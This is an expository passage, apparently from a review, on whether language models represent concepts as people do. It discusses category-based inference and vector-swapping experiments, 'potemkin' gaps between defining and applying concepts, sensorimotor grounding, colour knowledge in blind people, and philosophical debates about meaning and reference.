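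The four models were instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Mistral, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They gave the right answer for 84 to 90 per cent of the pairs chosen with the word-sense measure and 79 to 85 per cent of those chosen with the human measure. Replacing "are daxable" with "have feps" in half the questions made little difference. When the property in the question didn't match the one in the premise, the models answered no at least 83 per cent of the time, so their answers did not depend only on the two nouns.

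These scores don't rule out the possibility that the models relied only on similarity. For example, a model asked whether an eagle, a penguin, a bee and a cabinet are birds might say yes whenever the similarity to birds exceeded 0.5. It would be wrong only about the bee, so it would score 75 per cent, not far below what the models scored with the human measure.

The penguin and the bee provide a better test, because the penguin belongs to the category but the bee is more similar to it. Rodriguez and colleagues split the pairs for each category at the median similarity, so every member in the lower half is less similar to the category than every non-member in the upper half. On average, all four models leaned towards yes for the less similar members. They leaned towards no for the more similar non-members, except for Llama 3 with the human measure. Category membership therefore had an effect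 that similarity can't explain.

Similarity still mattered among members and among non-members. The models were more confident that a property extended to a typical member than to an unusual one, as Sloman's participants were. The human measure of similarity correlated with the probability of answering yes at 0.59 to 0.68. But these correlations combine members and non-members, so they are partly due to members being more similar to their category. The comparisons within each group are better evidence.

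It isn't clear how closely this pattern matches people's reasoning. Sloman tested only true members of a category, so his results don't show whether people would refuse to extend a property from birds to bats. People's reasoning also depends on the property. They may expect bears and whales to share an artery because both are mammals, but expect tigers and eagles to share a way of hunting because both are predators. An invented word for a property doesn't indicate which kind of similarity matters.

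The base versions of these models did worse in initial tests. They may be worse at reasoning about categories, or worse only at answering yes-or-no questions. Either way, we can't attribute the result to next-token prediction alone.

### Swapping part of a vector

A model's answers alone don't show which part of its processing produced them. Sakata and colleagues intervened on a model by adding and subtracting category vectors, and Rodriguez and colleagues swapped part of a vector from one question into another.

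Suppose researchers tell a model that birds are daxable and ask whether chairs are, and the model outputs "no". When they ask about robins instead, it outputs "yes". They then copy part of a vector from the robin question into the same position and layer of the chair question, and let the model finish. If the copied part represents whether the second noun is a kind of the first, the output for chairs should change to "yes".

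It is hard to know which part of the vector to copy, because the information may be spread over many numbers. For example, suppose a vector has two numbers, whose sum represents category membership and whose difference represents something else about the noun. The chair question produces (0, 2), with a sum of 2, and the robin question produces (5, 1), with a sum of 6. Copying only the first number from the robin vector would give (5, 2), which changes both the chair's sum and its difference. The correct replacement is (2, 4), which has the robin's sum and the chair's difference, although neither number comes from the robin vector. Rodriguez and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which learns such combinations from examples. The method rotates the vector so that the relevant information falls into a few numbers, then swaps only those.

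The researchers trained the method on 3,000 questions and tested it on the rest. The swaps worked best at the last token of the second noun, in the early to middle layers, and had little effect at the first noun. At the best positions, 80 to 90 per cent of the swaps produced the answer that category membership predicts. Because a flexible method might find an effect anywhere, the researchers also trained it to produce the irrelevant words "chart" and "view" in place of yes and no, and it always did worse at that.

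So part of the vector largely determines whether these models extend a property. But the model has already read both nouns by that point, so the swapped part could hold the result of comparing them rather than a stored link from robin to bird.

Rodriguez and colleagues then tested the same swaps only on pairs where similarity and category membership conflict. The success rate fell from 80–85 per cent to 63–67 per cent with the human measure of similarity, and by about 3 to 5 percentage points with the word-sense measure. In another experiment, they trained the method only on similar members and dissimilar non-members, so that it could succeed using either similarity or category membership. It then did much worse on the conflicting pairs, which suggests it had found a part of the vector that depended mostly on similarity.

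They conclude that the models' representations mix the two kinds of information. That is plausible, but the conflicting pairs are also harder for the models. If a model already tends to extend "daxable" from birds to bees, a perfect swap of whatever determines its answer would still produce that mistake. The researchers would count it as a failed swap because they scored the answers against true category membership. Scoring the swaps against the model's normal answers would show how much of the drop comes from the model's own errors.

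### Right definitions, wrong examples

A person who can define a haiku can usually recognise one. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that exams work for people because of this connection, and that the connection can fail for models. They call the failure a potemkin, after the fake villages supposedly built to look prosperous.

Mancoridis and colleagues treat a concept as a rule that divides possible examples and definitions into valid and invalid ones. People get concepts wrong in only a limited number of ways. For instance, someone who thinks that a haiku's lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will give a wrong definition and write wrong poems to match. A small set of questions, called a keystone, can therefore catch every likely human mistake. A person who follows the correct rule on the keystone will follow it everywhere. A model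 has potemkin understanding if it follows the correct rule on the keystone but not everywhere else, for example if it defines a haiku correctly and then accepts a poem with lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables.

To look for such cases, the researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, including slant rhyme, Nash equilibrium and the sunk cost fallacy. They first asked for definitions, which served as the keystone, and 94.2 per cent were correct. They then asked the models to classify examples, write new ones under certain constraints, and edit examples so that they did or did not fit the concept.

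The published classification rates are twice the actual error rates, so that guessing between two answers would score 1. The next table halves those rates and leaves the others as published. All the figures cover only concepts that the model defined correctly.

| Model | Errors in classifying | Errors in writing | Errors in editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% |
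| Llama 3.3 70B | 29% | 43% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 38% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| All seven | 28% | 40% | 40% |

The researchers also tested whether the models contradicted themselves. Each model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept, then classified it as one or the other in a separate conversation. Across nine models, the two answers conflicted about 11 per cent of the time. The rate was nearly a third for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and about 2 per cent for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length before answering.

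A third test needed no human graders. When a model answered an exam question correctly, it had to write five related questions, answer them and grade its own answers. It also had to grade versions of those answers to which it had added a subtle error. The grade differed from the expected one in about 31 per cent of cases. In one example, Claude correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then marked its own answer wrong.

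Mancoridis and colleagues call this last figure a lower bound on misunderstanding, because it misses cases where a model wrongly approves a wrong answer. But some of the disagreements they count may have other causes. A model might write an ambiguous question, make a calculation error, or fail to insert an error when asked to. The figure is therefore a lower bound on how often something goes wrong, but not necessarily on how often the model misunderstands the concept.

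### Are these mistakes inhuman?

The potemkin study's main claim is that no human would combine a correct definition with such mistakes. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students memorise definitions without being able to apply them. It also points out that the researchers did not give the tasks to people. The researchers chose their examples to illustrate errors that a person who understood the concept would not make, so the examples can't show how often people would fail, and the claim remains an assumption.

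The post accepts that people would probably make fewer errors than the models, but criticises the doubled rates for making the results look worse. It then halves the rates for all three tasks, although only the classification rates had been doubled. Its figure of 20 per cent for writing and editing should therefore be 40 per cent.

Some of these errors probably have little to do with understanding. In game theory, a model might have to write a payoff table with no repeated numbers and an equilibrium at given probabilities. It could understand what an equilibrium is and still get the arithmetic wrong, as many students do. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2-VL failed at this kind of task for every concept they had defined correctly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed for 22 per cent of the game theory concepts but none of the psychological biases.

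The psychology labels are also uncertain, but here because readers could reasonably disagree about whether, for example, a worried teenager is catastrophising. The researchers took posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Three psychologists judged whether each post showed a given bias, and the majority view counted as correct. DeepSeek-R1 misclassified 41 per cent of these posts, compared with 9 per cent of the examples from game theory, which has exact definitions.

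The researchers anticipated the objection that a definition alone is too easy a test. In a simulation, they also required a model to answer several classification questions correctly before crediting it with the keystone, and this helped only modestly. But they counted a concept as understood only if the model then got ten more questions right, which makes occasional mistakes look like a lack of understanding. A model that is right 95 per cent of the time would get all ten right only 60 per cent of the time, and one that is right 72 per cent of the time would do so about 4 per cent of the time.

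The framework also assumes that each concept has one correct rule. That suits haikus and Nash equilibria better than everyday concepts, about which McCloskey and Glucksberg's students often contradicted themselves. A model that showed some inconsistency about slant rhymes would be behaving as people do. It is harder to excuse a model that writes an example of a concept and then rejects it, because it could have chosen a clear example.

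Mancoridis and colleagues take the contradictions to show that models contain conflicting representations of the same idea. They looked only at outputs, so they can't rule out that models have a single representation and use it unreliably. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) similarly proposes that explaining a procedure, such as comparing decimals, and carrying it out depend on separate pathways inside a model. Swapping vectors could test whether two tasks share a representation. They do if, for example, the part of a vector that controls how a model defines a slant rhyme also controls which examples it accepts.

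### Knowing and applying in later studies

All seven models in the main potemkin experiment date from 2024 or early 2025 and had training beyond next-token prediction, so its rates don't cover base models or the leading systems of 2026. Several later studies have tested for the same kind of gap on other tasks.

*Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) had two small OpenAI models compete in a simulated market. Across 135 judgements, GPT-4.1-mini stated the relevant principle correctly 37 times but acted on it correctly once. The newer GPT-5-mini stated it correctly 36 times and acted on it correctly 20 times. The newer model improved only at applying the principle, but two models and one game are too few to establish a trend.

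Definitions may be a poor starting point. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) found that models detected irrelevant material in definitions, but often failed to detect when something was missing and sometimes rejected correct definitions. The paper attributes this to next-token prediction, which it argues teaches models which words occur together instead of how concepts are related. Its evidence doesn't establish that explanation, since testing it would require comparing models trained in different ways.

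*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) shows that the gap between identifying what a character knows or believes and using this to predict or judge the character's behaviour varies widely between tests. On one set of questions, a Llama model identified the knowledge or belief correctly 99.4 per cent of the time but applied it correctly only 27.5 per cent of the time. On a second set, the gap was at most 8.5 percentage points for the models tested, and on a third, a Qwen model did better on one of the applied tasks than on the direct questions. The researchers recovered part of the missing performance by intervening, so at least some of the failures came from models not applying knowledge they already had.

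## What do concepts learned from text lack?

People learn what a lemon is partly by seeing, squeezing and tasting one, while a model trained only on text learns it from what people write about lemons. Whether the model's concept lacks something depends on how much of that experience gets into text, and on whether the experience is part of the concept or only a way of acquiring it.

### Grounded cognition

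Theories of grounded cognition hold that sensory, motor and emotional experience is part of a concept. On this view, someone who thinks about a lemon partly re-creates the experience of seeing and tasting one, using some of the same brain systems, a process psychologists call simulation. The traditional view is that the brain stores concepts in a code that isn't tied to any one sense. If so, a learner might be able to acquire the same code from words alone.

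*Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* summarises evidence for simulation. Language about actions activates the motor cortex, which controls movement, and language about colour activates visual areas. The strength of a word's sensory and motor associations also seems to affect reading. *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts* (2026) reports that stronger associations made Mandarin words easier to recognise.

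Critics object that much of this evidence is correlational. A reader might understand the word "kick" first and picture a kick afterwards. Simulation could be necessary for having the concept, helpful but not necessary, or only a by-product.

Language models offer a partial test of whether concepts depend on simulation. If a model without senses matches people on some aspect of a concept, simulation isn't needed to produce that match. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because text may leave out information that a learner could have used.

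### From feelings to footwork

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (2025), Xu, Peng and colleagues looked for the aspects of concepts on which models and people differ, using two sets of human ratings that share about 4,442 English words. (This is a different team from the Xu and colleagues who tested base models on THINGS.)

For the Glasgow ratings, 829 people rated qualities such as how pleasant, exciting, large or easy to imagine a thing is. For the Lancaster ratings, 3,500 people rated how much they experience a thing through each of six senses, including sensations inside the body, and through actions of five body parts, such as the legs or torso. "Flower", for example, has one rating for smell and another for the torso.

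The researchers put the same questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. The models at first replied that they had no body, so the researchers asked instead how much "human beings" experience each thing. The test therefore measures how accurately a model describes human experience, and a model could score perfectly on smell without ever having smelled anything.

Xu, Peng and colleagues calculated how well one person's ratings agreed with another's and used that as a standard. They then counted the scales on which a model's agreement with individual people was not detectably lower than this standard.

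| Kind of scale | GPT-4 | All four models |
|---|---|---|
| Neither sensory nor motor | 7 of 7 | 16 of 28 |
| Sensory | 4 of 6 | 4 of 24 |
| Motor | 2 of 5 | 2 of 20 |

GPT-4 was the only model to reach the human standard on any sensory or motor scale. The human comparison for those scales used far fewer pairs of people, which should have made shortfalls harder to detect, yet the researchers found more shortfalls on those scales than on the others. The pattern also held when they controlled for how concrete the words were.

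The decline was more uneven when they combined the scales and compared tables of similarities between words. For the two OpenAI models, the match with people was only about 0.02 lower for the sensory scales than for the non-sensory ones, but about 0.21 lower for the motor scales. For the two Google models, the match was more than 0.2 lower for both the sensory and the motor scales, with no significant difference between the two kinds of scale.

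Xu, Peng and colleagues suggest two reasons for the models' weakness on movement. People may write less about the movements involved in everyday things, or motor concepts may depend more on having a body. The researchers cite evidence that damage to the motor cortex impairs people's processing of action words. This supports the second explanation for people but doesn't rule out the first for models.

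The wording of the question also seems to matter. GPT-4's ratings of how much people experience things with their hands and arms had a correlation of 0.66 with human ratings. Its answers had a correlation of 0.88 with a separate set of ratings about grasping. People know what it means to grasp a cup, but may be less sure how much they "experience" one with an arm. Part of the motor gap may therefore come from the question's unusual wording.

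### Does adding vision help?

OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini learned from images as well as text, while the companies' older models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, learned from text alone. If training on images helped, the newer models should have improved most on the scales closest to vision. Xu, Peng and colleagues measured how close each scale was to vision by correlating it with the visual scale in the human data. The correlation was 0.69 for ease of imagining and close to 0 for taste and the torso.

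The newer models improved more on the visual scales. How closely a scale relates to vision explained about 70 per cent of the variation in improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and 26 per cent from PaLM 2 to Gemini. But each calculation uses only 18 scales, and the models in each pair differ in much more than their use of images. The researchers acknowledge that the companies haven't published enough about their training to separate the effects. They also report that DeepSeek-V3, a text model, performed about as well as GPT-4, so images can't be the only way to reach that level.

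*Grounded Concreteness* (Roy, Wang and MacLellan, 2026) compared two open Llama text models with the vision models that Meta built from them, giving all four only text. On seven standard sets of questions, the smaller vision model scored 77.5 per cent and its text counterpart 68.0 per cent. The larger vision model scored 85.5 per cent and its counterpart 78.8 per cent. The vision models' advantage was greatest on questions with the most concrete words, as one would expect if training on images had helped.

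However, the vision models also did better on abstract questions. The tests included pronouns and social situations as well as physical objects, so a gain of nearly ten points suggests the models differed in more than vision. The vision models are larger, with 11 and 90 billion parameters instead of 8 and 70 billion, and had further training. The researchers also pooled the seven tests before sorting the questions by concreteness, so the most concrete questions may have come mainly from tests on which the vision models did well for other reasons.

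In *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that vision gave models almost no advantage on questions about perception itself, such as which fruit has the roughest skin or whether frying fish is louder than steaming it. Across four pairs of models, adding vision raised accuracy by an average of only 2.3 percentage points. The best model tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 69 per cent, compared with 86 per cent for people.

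Many models did worse on the visual questions than on the others. Llama 3.2 3B, for example, scored 38 per cent on vision and 71 per cent on the other senses. But some visual questions, such as which way a 7 faces after a rotation, require spatial reasoning, so a wrong answer doesn't necessarily mean that the model lacks a visual concept.

In a second test, Yang and colleagues checked whether the models' vectors for 349 sensory adjectives were closer to those of synonyms than to those of antonyms, as "small" should be closer to "little" than to "big". BERT scored 72 per cent and VisualBERT, a version trained on images, scored 64. CLIP had the best score on visual words, at 75 per cent, but was worse than BERT on words for the other senses. The test is hard for any method based on co-occurrence because opposites appear in much the same sentences, and training on images evidently doesn't always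 correct the problem.

Small models show a similar pattern. According to *Augustinian BabyLM* (2026), attempts to train them on images and limited text have mostly failed to beat the standard baselines, and training on captions, which are a poor sample of language, has sometimes made their language worse. The paper's method uses visual information only to set the starting vectors for some words, then trains on ordinary text. The paper also records how often the model saw each word and whether the word's starting vector used visual information, which should make any effect of vision easier to isolate.

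### What comes to mind for "justice"

Grounded theories hold that even abstract concepts, such as justice, draw on experience. Someone thinking about art, for example, might recall a painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert. *The Grounding Gap* tested whether models draw on the same kinds of content by repeating, with models, two studies in which people had listed what came to mind for abstract words.

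In the first experiment, 21 models listed four properties for each of 293 nouns, in each of ten runs. Another model sorted the properties into four categories: sensory and motor features, emotions and other internal states, social situations, and verbal associations. For "sympathy", properties in these categories might be "hug", "joy", "friends" and "sun", respectively.

The researchers then calculated how often each category came up for each word, and correlated these figures with the human ones. A model can match the human average and still differ from people on individual words. Suppose people give sensory properties 60 per cent of the time for "art" and 20 per cent for "theory", while a model does the reverse. Both would average 40 per cent.

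The second experiment asked for five clues to each word and sorted them into categories. A third asked models to rate nouns from 1 to 7 on 14 scales, such as how strongly they relate each noun to emotion. The next table gives the best correlation with people's responses for each task. Where it gives two figures, the paper reports each in a different place.

| Task | Best model | Human ceiling |
|---|---|---|
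| Properties of 293 abstract nouns | 0.37 | 0.97 |
| Clues for 236 abstract words | 0.33 or 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Clues for 119 concrete words | 0.53 | 0.92 or 0.97 |
| Ratings of 751 nouns | 0.76 | 0.89 or 0.78 |

In the first experiment, the models listed more verbal associations than people did and fewer emotions and internal states. They also resembled one another more than they resembled people, even when they came from different companies. Larger models were no better. Gemma 3 scored 0.27 with 4 billion parameters and 0.20 with 27 billion. Llama 3.1 70B scored highest, ahead of much newer models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

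The table only partly supports the paper's conclusion that the gap is specific to abstract concepts. Models did better on concrete words, but the best score was still far below the ceiling, so some of the gap must come from how models list properties in general.

The human ceiling, which estimates how closely two groups of people would agree in the same study, may also be too high for a fair comparison. In the first experiment, people responded to German words, while the models responded to English translations. Any shift in meaning in translation lowers the models' scores but not the ceiling. The second experiment used English instructions and still produced a large gap, so translation can't be the main explanation.

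### Can a model code the answers?

Using a model to sort the properties raises a similar problem. In the first experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did the sorting and matched a human expert's labels on 67.2 per cent of properties, while two human coders in the original study had agreed on 76.8 per cent. The model used in the second experiment matched the human labels on 69.3 per cent, slightly better than the 64.25 per cent agreement between two people.

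To check whether coding errors had produced the gap, the researchers had the answers of three leading models coded by hand. This changed the average correlation by only about 0.014 and the share of properties in each category by about two percentage points. Errors by the coding model are therefore unlikely to explain the large shortage of emotional properties.

This check doesn't cover every difference between coders. The original researchers coded the people's answers, while a single coding model coded all the language models' answers. If the researchers and the coding model drew the line between a sensory feature and a verbal association differently, the language models' correlation with people would fall even if the answers were the same. The human ceiling would not fall, because it compares answers coded by one team. Using one coding model for all the language models could also make them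 look more alike. For the second experiment, the people's original answers are public, so the researchers could run them through the coding model and recalculate the gap.

*The Grounding Gap* attributes the reliance on verbal associations to training on prediction from text. This is plausible, but the open models were mostly chat versions and the closed ones were commercial systems, all of which had training beyond next-token prediction. Developers may have taught them to give tidy, dictionary-like answers. Repeating the test on base models would show how much of the pattern was there before that training.

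### Knowledge that models don't volunteer

The results on the rating task are very different. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came within 0.13 of the ceiling reported in the main text and within 0.02 of the lower one in the appendix. The lower ceiling seems more reliable because it is calculated separately for each scale, with values from 0.62 to 0.91 and an average of 0.78. By that standard, the best models rate words about as well as the human data allow.

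Ratings of sensory content improved sharply with model size. The correlation between Llama 3.1's ratings and people's was −0.16 with 8 billion parameters and 0.73 with 70 billion. Several commercial models exceeded 0.85. Newer models may therefore largely lack the sensory weakness that Xu, Peng and colleagues found in older ones, at least in ratings, although the two studies used different words and scales. Ratings of movement were still poor, with a correlation of only 0.12 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and larger models were not consistently better than smaller ones in the same family. But this study had only one movement scale.

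The same results provide little evidence that sensory knowledge requires images. On the sensory scales, the text model Qwen3 8B scored 0.81, while Qwen3-VL 8B, which also handles images, scored 0.30. The two models may differ in more than vision, but vision was not enough to produce human-like ratings.

So models can judge that a word relates to emotion when asked, but they mention emotion less than people do when free to choose what to mention. A prompt can also change how a model represents what it is describing. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025) reports that asking a text-only model to "see" or "hear" made the similarities among its representations more like those in models trained on images or sound. The same prompts also improved the model's answers to questions about pictures described in text.

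*The Grounding Gap* looked for signs of this knowledge inside two tuned Gemma 3 models, using sparse autoencoders. The researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro write sentences ending in a particular noun, such as "surprise", then removed the noun and recorded which features were active at the end of the remaining text. They kept features that responded to at least five nouns from the same category. For most of the 14 scales, they found a feature whose activity correlated with the human ratings at between 0.6 and 0.8. The correlations were weaker for space, quantity and time.

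The researchers used the same ratings to pick the best feature for each scale and to measure its correlation, which inflates the correlations somewhat. But with 751 words, an unrelated feature would typically have a correlation of less than 0.1, and even the best of thousands would be far below 0.6. It is harder to tell what the features represent. One feature that tracked sensory ratings responded mainly to edible things. A model that merely groups foods together would have such a feature, and the feature would match human taste ratings without representing taste.

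In a steering test, the researchers held a feature at a high value while Gemma 3 4B listed properties. The social feature raised the share of social properties by 14.7 percentage points, and the internal-state feature raised the share of emotional ones by 9.4. The sensory and motor features each added about 5 points. The features therefore influence what the model lists, but the researchers treat the test only as a check on their labels. Holding a feature at a high value doesn't make the model mention emotion for the same words that people do.

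### Colour without sight

Colour should be especially hard to learn from text because people detect it only by sight, and it was the most common reason for a base model's errors in the odd-one-out task. Yet language models can report that strawberries are red and that red is closer to orange than to green. They may encode an object's colour but give it little weight when comparing objects overall.

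People born blind, like language models, learn about colour without seeing it. Many people born blind know which colours are close to each other and that colours form a circle, according to *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* cites work in which blind and sighted adults gave nearly identical similarity judgments for words such as "sparkle" and "glimpse".

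Some of this knowledge goes beyond memorised facts. Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021), in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, found that blind people can explain and predict colours. According to the National Eye Institute (2021), blind participants understood that two bananas are likely to be the same colour and why. In a summary reproduced in *theories of color among blind people* (2021), Kim reports that blind adults often disagreed about the colours of familiar things such as strawberries and stop signs, but made the same predictions as sighted people about unfamiliar objects, based on whether the object was natural or man-made and whether its colour mattered to its function.

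Kim argues that people develop intuitive theories of colour, and are more likely to learn these than arbitrary pairs such as strawberry and red. Language models do well on those pairs, which occur together in text. A model and a blind person may therefore agree about colour for different reasons. Giving base models the questions about unfamiliar objects would test whether text alone also teaches them such theories.

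Blind people's knowledge of appearance has limits too. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, compared how blind and sighted people sorted animals. According to *Haptic Compensation in Blind People’s Conceptual Representations*, both groups judged elephants larger than bears, but only sighted people judged bears larger than cows. Blind participants also had difficulty sorting animals by colour. *Haptic Compensation* describes another study in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables but didn't use colour to group them, much like a model that can state colours but doesn't use them in comparisons.

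Sighted people may not say enough about such things. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, argued that they don't for typical animal colours. Other associations seem to be learned from language, but more weakly. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people blind from an early age also judged red heavier than yellow, but less strongly than sighted people did.

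The comparison supports the claim that a learner can acquire much of the structure of colour without seeing it, so a model's lack of sight doesn't by itself show that its colour concepts are empty. But blind people can touch, hear, move and feel. They can use properties they perceive, such as roughness, to make sense of colour, and they talk with others about objects they are holding. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a learner with no senses at all could do as well.

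Similar judgments can also come from different representations. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* cites evidence that blind adults' brains respond differently to words for things they can't perceive, such as "rainbow", than to both abstract words, such as "freedom", and words for things they can perceive, such as "rain".

### Training on human ratings

If models lack sensory and motor knowledge, developers could try to supply it directly. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on people's sensory and motor ratings of English words. On the test words, the correlation between the model's similarity table and the human one rose from 0.19 to 0.72.

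Training on Dutch ratings also raised the score for English words, to 0.58. The match on motor scales rose from 0.11 to 0.35, even though the Dutch ratings covered only the senses. When the researchers presented the training material as questions and answers instead of ratings, the model improved much less on the rating task.

Wu and colleagues conclude that training reorganised the model's representations in a more human-like way. Another explanation is that the model learned how people use the rating scales. Before training, GPT-4o-mini's visual ratings had a correlation of −0.08 with people's, even though it accepts images and can describe what many things look like. It is unlikely to have learned the appearance of objects from a few thousand numbers, but it could have learned what a high visual rating means. The poor transfer from questions and answers also suggests that much of the gain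 was specific to the rating task.

The study compared the model's ratings with people's, so it doesn't show whether training changed the concepts the model uses in other tasks. The property-listing task from *The Grounding Gap* could test this, because it doesn't ask for ratings. If training changed more than how the model uses the rating scales, the trained model should mention sensory experience for the same words that people do.

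## Does human-like organisation amount to understanding?

A base model places robins near thrushes, separates animals from tools and can order animals by size. Whether it understands the word "robin" depends partly on what understanding requires, and people who disagree about language models often have different requirements in mind. Some say that words must refer to things outside language. Others say that concepts must play the right part in inference, so that a system that learns something is a robin concludes that it has feathers. Still others equate understanding with an internal organisation that unifies what one knows. Whether a system understands in any of these senses is a different question from whether it has conscious experience, that is, whether it feels like anything to be that system.

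According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half of the language-processing researchers in a 2022 survey agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

### The octopus on the telegraph line

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a model trained only on text could not learn to understand language. Their argument starts by defining meaning as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), written *M* ⊆ *E* × *I*, where *E* is the set of expressions in a language and *I* is the set of communicative intents, which are what speakers want to get across. In each pair, a speaker can use the expression *e* to get across the intent *i*. One pair might consist of "Open the window!" and the wish that the listener open a particular window. To understand an expression is to work out *i* from *e*.

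Bender and Koller argue that intents concern something outside language, such as the window, and that a language model's training text contains expressions but no intents. They conclude that the text doesn't contain enough information to match expressions with intents, so a model that learns from form alone cannot learn meaning, however much text it processes.

They illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an undersea telegraph cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus replies with the sort of praise B used to send, and A may accept it because she supplies the meaning herself.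 But when a bear chases A and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus has no useful answer.

Bender and Koller allow that the octopus might notice that "coconut" and "mango" occur in similar contexts. Evidence that a model groups words as people do therefore doesn't count against their argument. They deny that the octopus learns from this grouping what a coconut is. If someone lowered a coconut and a rope into the water, it couldn't tell which was the coconut.

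The bear and coconut examples support different conclusions. When Bender and Koller prompted GPT-2 with a description of the bear emergency, it produced, "You're not going to get away with this!" But the octopus has overheard only two people, and a large model's training text probably includes many accounts of people fending off bears. A later model trained on more of the same kind of text could give sensible advice, so failure with the bear may only show that a learner has had too little text. The coconut is a harder case because no amount of text would give the octopus contact with a coconut.

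Text also contains more information about intents than Bender and Koller suggest. A novel may say that a woman asked her son to open the window because the room was hot, which links a request to the reason for it. Bender and Koller can reply that the reason is only more text. The dispute then depends on whether a learner can infer from enough text what produced it, which a definition of meaning can't settle.

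### Meaning as a role

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue that a learner can do this, at least in part, because meaning doesn't depend on reference. People understand "justice" and "perpetual motion machine", though neither has an object to point at. "Morning star" and "evening star" both refer to Venus, but people had a separate concept for each before they knew that they were the same planet.

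Even concrete words are hard to explain on the view that reference determines meaning. Piantadosi and Hill ask the reader to imagine postage stamps made of clear glass, stamps larger than a house, and stamps that ants make from scent. Nobody who knows the word has considered all of these, so a set of known referents can't fix the concept. In each case, someone pays for the stamp and attaches it to a letter to have the letter delivered. This is the concept's role among other concepts, such as payment and delivery. When credit cards became a form of payment, people knew straight away that they could buy stamps with them.

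Philosophers call this view conceptual role theory. For example, force equals mass times acceleration. Most people who know the equation can't say what force or mass ultimately is, but they can use each of the three concepts to reason about the other two.

If roles determine meaning, researchers can't tell from a model's training data and objective whether its words have meaning. They have to examine how its internal states relate to one another. Piantadosi and Hill expect text to reveal some of the right relations because people's conceptual roles produced it. They compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the Moon's movements, which is possible because gravity produces them. They also cite mathematical results showing that a record of one variable can sometimes reveal the shape of a system with several variables. For instance, a record of a pendulum's position reveals its speed.

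The examples of words without referents don't quite refute Bender and Koller, who define meaning in terms of what speakers want to communicate, not objects. They say these intentions can be about abstract or hypothetical worlds, and someone who mentions a perpetual motion machine still wants to communicate something. Piantadosi and Hill therefore also need to explain a model's intentions. They argue that a model's sentences express internal states that have conceptual roles. They also argue that large models probably plan their output in some implicit way, but they don't demonstrate this.

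The theory also requires more than similarity. "Hot" and "cold" occur in similar sentences, but part of the role of "hot" is the inference that hot soup isn't cold. Most comparisons between models and people measure which concepts are alike, so they test only part of a role. The experiments with the invented property "daxable" come closer to testing the whole role because they test inference, but those models had instruction tuning, so training on prediction alone may not explain the result.

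Conceptual role theorists also disagree about whether a role includes perception and action. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) points out that even inferentialism, which explains meaning through inference, requires some interaction with the world. A person goes from seeing a cat to saying "this is a cat", and from hearing that sentence to acting on it. A model trained only on text could learn the inferences between sentences but would lack these links to perception and action.

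Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as an optional part of a concept's role that matters more for some concepts than for others. They accept that the octopus lacks other parts too, such as what a coconut looks like. On this view, text should teach "justice" more completely than "lemon". But *The Grounding Gap* found that the associations models listed matched people's less well for abstract words than for concrete ones. Those models had training beyond next-token prediction, and associations are only one part of a concept's role. Still, the result is some evidence against the view that abstract concepts are easier to learn from text.

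### What would make a vector refer to anything?

A defender of language models could instead accept that meaning needs reference and argue that models have it. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad illustrated the difficulty by imagining someone who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads to more symbols that the reader can't interpret. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) raises the same problem for language models, which compute with vectors instead of symbols. The defender has to explain why a vector would be about dogs, and not just about the word "dog" and its neighbours.

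Philosophers distinguish a representation's vehicle from its content. The vehicle is the part of the system that does the representing, such as a direction in a model's vector space, and the content is what it represents. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) note that researchers use the word "feature" for both. Finding a direction that separates birds from other things identifies a vehicle but doesn't settle whether its content is birds, things with feathers or the contexts in which people write "bird".

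In a 2026 post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière give two conditions for reference, which they take from mainstream theories of how brains represent things. An internal state must carry information about something in the world, and evolution, learning or training must have selected the state because carrying that information helped the system succeed.

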